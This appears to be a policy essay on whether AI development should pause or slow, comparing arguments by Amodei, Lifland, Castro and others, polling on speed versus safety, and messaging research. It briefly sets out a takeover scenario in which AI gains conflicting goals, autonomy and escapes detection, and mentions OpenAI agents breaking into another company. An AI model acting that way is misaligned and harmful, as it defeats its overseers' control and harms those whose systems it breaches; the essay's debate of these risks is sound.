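Daniel Castro's article for the Center for Data Innovation, published the next day, doesn't depend on any of the four claims. He argues that better AI gives researchers better safety tools, which reverses the enabler frame by making capabilities serve safety. This isn't a strong reason to reject a pause, because researchers can keep using existing models during one, and Amodei calls those models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

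Castro also argues that the danger is too speculative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replied that no evidence supports any such number. He pointed out that to kill everyone, AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle.

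A long chain of conditions makes an outcome less likely, but not necessarily unlikely enough to ignore. Five steps with a 60% chance each have a combined chance of about 8%. If nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk at 10%, the same is true of an estimate low enough to ignore. Castro is right that the fact that a scenario is frightening isn't evidence that it's likely. But he needs a reason other than uncertainty to think the risk is small.

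On 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because Amodei's case depends heavily on the third reason. Even if people can eventually build safe AI, they may not be able to do it at the current speed, or even at a somewhat lower one.

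Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he thought American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

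The main disagreement is about time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He welcomed one of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its future ones. But he wanted it to be longer, because his group's modelling suggested fairly short delays:

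| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for each improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout. By the same modelling, delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. A six-week delay to one project can therefore give safety researchers much less than six extra weeks.

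Amodei's word "infeasible" reflects a common view of the companies' position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI leaders who agree that a slowdown may be necessary, though none is in a position to slow down alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputed this in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, arguing that the situation had become so dangerous that even a single laboratory would be right to stop, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. How convincing his argument is depends on how large someone thinks L is.

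The positions line up with the four claims as follows:

| Speaker | Main claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The employees | Precondition | Prepare to slow down |
| Amodei | Precondition, with open tradeoffs | Slow down but don't pause |
| Lifland | Precondition, with safety many years away | Pause, then negotiate |
| Huang | No-tradeoff, with some of the market claim | Run fast |
| Zuckerberg | Market | No industry-wide slowdown |
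| Castro | None of the four | Keep improving AI and invest in safety |

Lifland never says that safety serves capabilities, but he wants to delay AI only until people know how to build it safely. Everyone who relies on the precondition claim favours slowing AI or preparing to slow it, though they differ widely on how much. The two who rely on the no-tradeoff and market claims oppose slowing it.

### What the public says about speed and safety

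None of this shows how the messages affect people who hear them. Recent American polls are a starting point. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describe the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from February.

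Other pollsters have asked people to weigh speed against safety, including Gallup in a 2025 survey that Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted in the same week as AP-NORC's. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 call for a pause, asked about a pause directly.

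| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | The speed of AI's development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The speed of AI's advance | Too quick 63%, about right 19%, too slow 2%, not sure 16% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keeping safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Keep the rules 80%, develop AI as quickly as possible 9% |
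| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What AI companies should do, with four options | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds support it |

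The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions matter most here because large majorities chose safety rules even after hearing that the rules might slow AI down. An advocate who hides this tradeoff to win public support for such rules is probably hiding something most people would accept. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer, and neither question specified how long the delay would be or what people would miss in the meantime.

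Labow reports that majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% called staying ahead of China important, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people rank this against safety. Two earlier surveys made voters choose between the two. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey in which most voters also chose safety.

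Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Nearly two-thirds of respondents supported one when the Future of Life Institute asked about it directly, but only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. The polls were a year apart and worded differently, so the comparison is rough.

A cleaner one comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The group's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters included two questions about banning a new local data centre. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose an identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards.

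This comes closest to evidence for the critics' fear. People who would support a ban when they see no safeguards can change their minds when offered safeguards, which is reasonable if the safeguards work. If a company persuaded people that market pressure or cheap safety methods had already dealt with the danger, support for a pause might also fall, but without good reason. However, the institute varied the policy on offer rather than a message about AI, and the ban it asked about concerned data centres, not training runs.

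People also mean different things by "slow." Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. They want to prevent a sudden acceleration. Many of the 47% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down probably want AI to move more slowly than it does now. An advocate who cites that 47% in support of pacing should explain which kind of slowing they mean.

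### What experiments on other subjects suggest

No published experiment seems to have compared support for slowing AI among people who read that safety serves capabilities, people who read about tradeoffs and people who read about danger. Researchers could fairly easily give each message to a separate random group and ask everyone whether companies should stop, slow down or carry on. Detecting a change in support for stopping from 30% to 35% would take roughly 1,400 people per group. Researchers should also test legislative staff, who may react differently from the public. For now, the best evidence comes from research on other topics.

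Climate campaigners have long tried to win support by talking about the side benefits of cutting emissions, such as new industries and a more caring society. In 2016 the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues published a survey of more than 6,000 people in 24 countries, which found that people who expected such benefits were more willing to act on climate change, even if they weren't convinced it was important. This supports AE Studio's hope that an argument about benefits can reach people who don't fear the danger.

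But Bain's survey shows only that the beliefs and the willingness are correlated. In an experiment the same year, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath gave Americans different reasons for climate policy and found that arguments about side benefits won no more support than the usual argument about risk. Climate policy also differs from AI safety. Someone who supports wind farms for the jobs still helps to cut emissions, but someone who supports alignment research because it improves products may see no reason to support a pause, which would delay those products.

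Research on diversity suggests another danger. Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan found that about 80% of Fortune 500 companies explained their interest in a diverse workforce with a "business case", arguing that diversity improves performance, while fewer than 5% argued mainly from fairness. In experiments published in 2023, LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology and Black students read different versions of such statements. Those who read the business case expected to feel less at home in the company than those who read about fairness, partly because they feared the company would judge them as members of a group.

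Readers inferred from the business case that the company's commitment might depend on results. Similarly, if a company says it values safety because it sells, listeners may reasonably ask what will happen when safety stops selling. The comparison is limited because Georgeac and Rattan measured how job applicants expected to feel, not which policies voters would support, and because AI safety isn't part of anyone's identity. Their findings apply more directly to recruitment, where engineers who care about safety might trust an AI company less if it talks about safety only as a source of profit.

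Who delivers the message may matter as much as its content. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in the technology was also low and had hardly changed in a year. An assurance from Huang or Zuckerberg that nobody needs to slow down may therefore have little effect on the public, though it could have more effect on officials who want to hear it.

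### Whether officials would listen to anything else

AE Studio defended its message on strategic grounds. If officials ignore anyone who talks about danger or delay, as the Trump administration seemed to in early 2025, an upbeat message about safety is better than none.

By late 2026 this was no longer true of officials in general. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all expressed support for slowing frontier AI. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. But Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump still opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

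The change doesn't prove that AE Studio misjudged Washington in 2025. Nobody had yet seen OpenAI's agents break into another company, and AI wasn't speeding up its own development as visibly as it is now. Events since then may have persuaded people whom no message would have persuaded. AE Studio's argument may still be the best one for Trump's circle, since it presents alignment as a way to beat China.

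That argument could lead to the subsidies that AE Studio asked for, but it can't lead to a slowdown, because it assumes that a slowdown is out of the question. People who think better-funded research will be enough can accept those terms, but anyone who agrees with Lifland that safety needs many more years would be giving up that time, which matters most, for a modest budget.

Officials also keep track of what companies have said. In his August letter, Sanders quoted promises to pause that Anthropic made in 2023 and that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025, and demanded that the companies keep them. An opponent of a pause could use AE Studio's line that "on balance, alignment is not a cost" in the same way. If AE Studio later asked for two years of slower progress, a senator could fairly ask why alignment needs the delay if it is not a cost.

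The employees' statement shows that an advocate can open with AI's benefits without creating this problem. It begins with a "dramatically better future" but also says plainly that society may need time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories mostly worked on AI already, so their agreement doesn't show that a sceptical official would listen, and Trump was unmoved. But they didn't have to deny a cost to get support from companies that would bear much of it. AE Studio's first essay left room for the same approach by saying in a footnote that a global pause might eventually become plausible. An advocate who keeps that footnote in every version can ask for research money now and a slowdown later without contradicting themselves.
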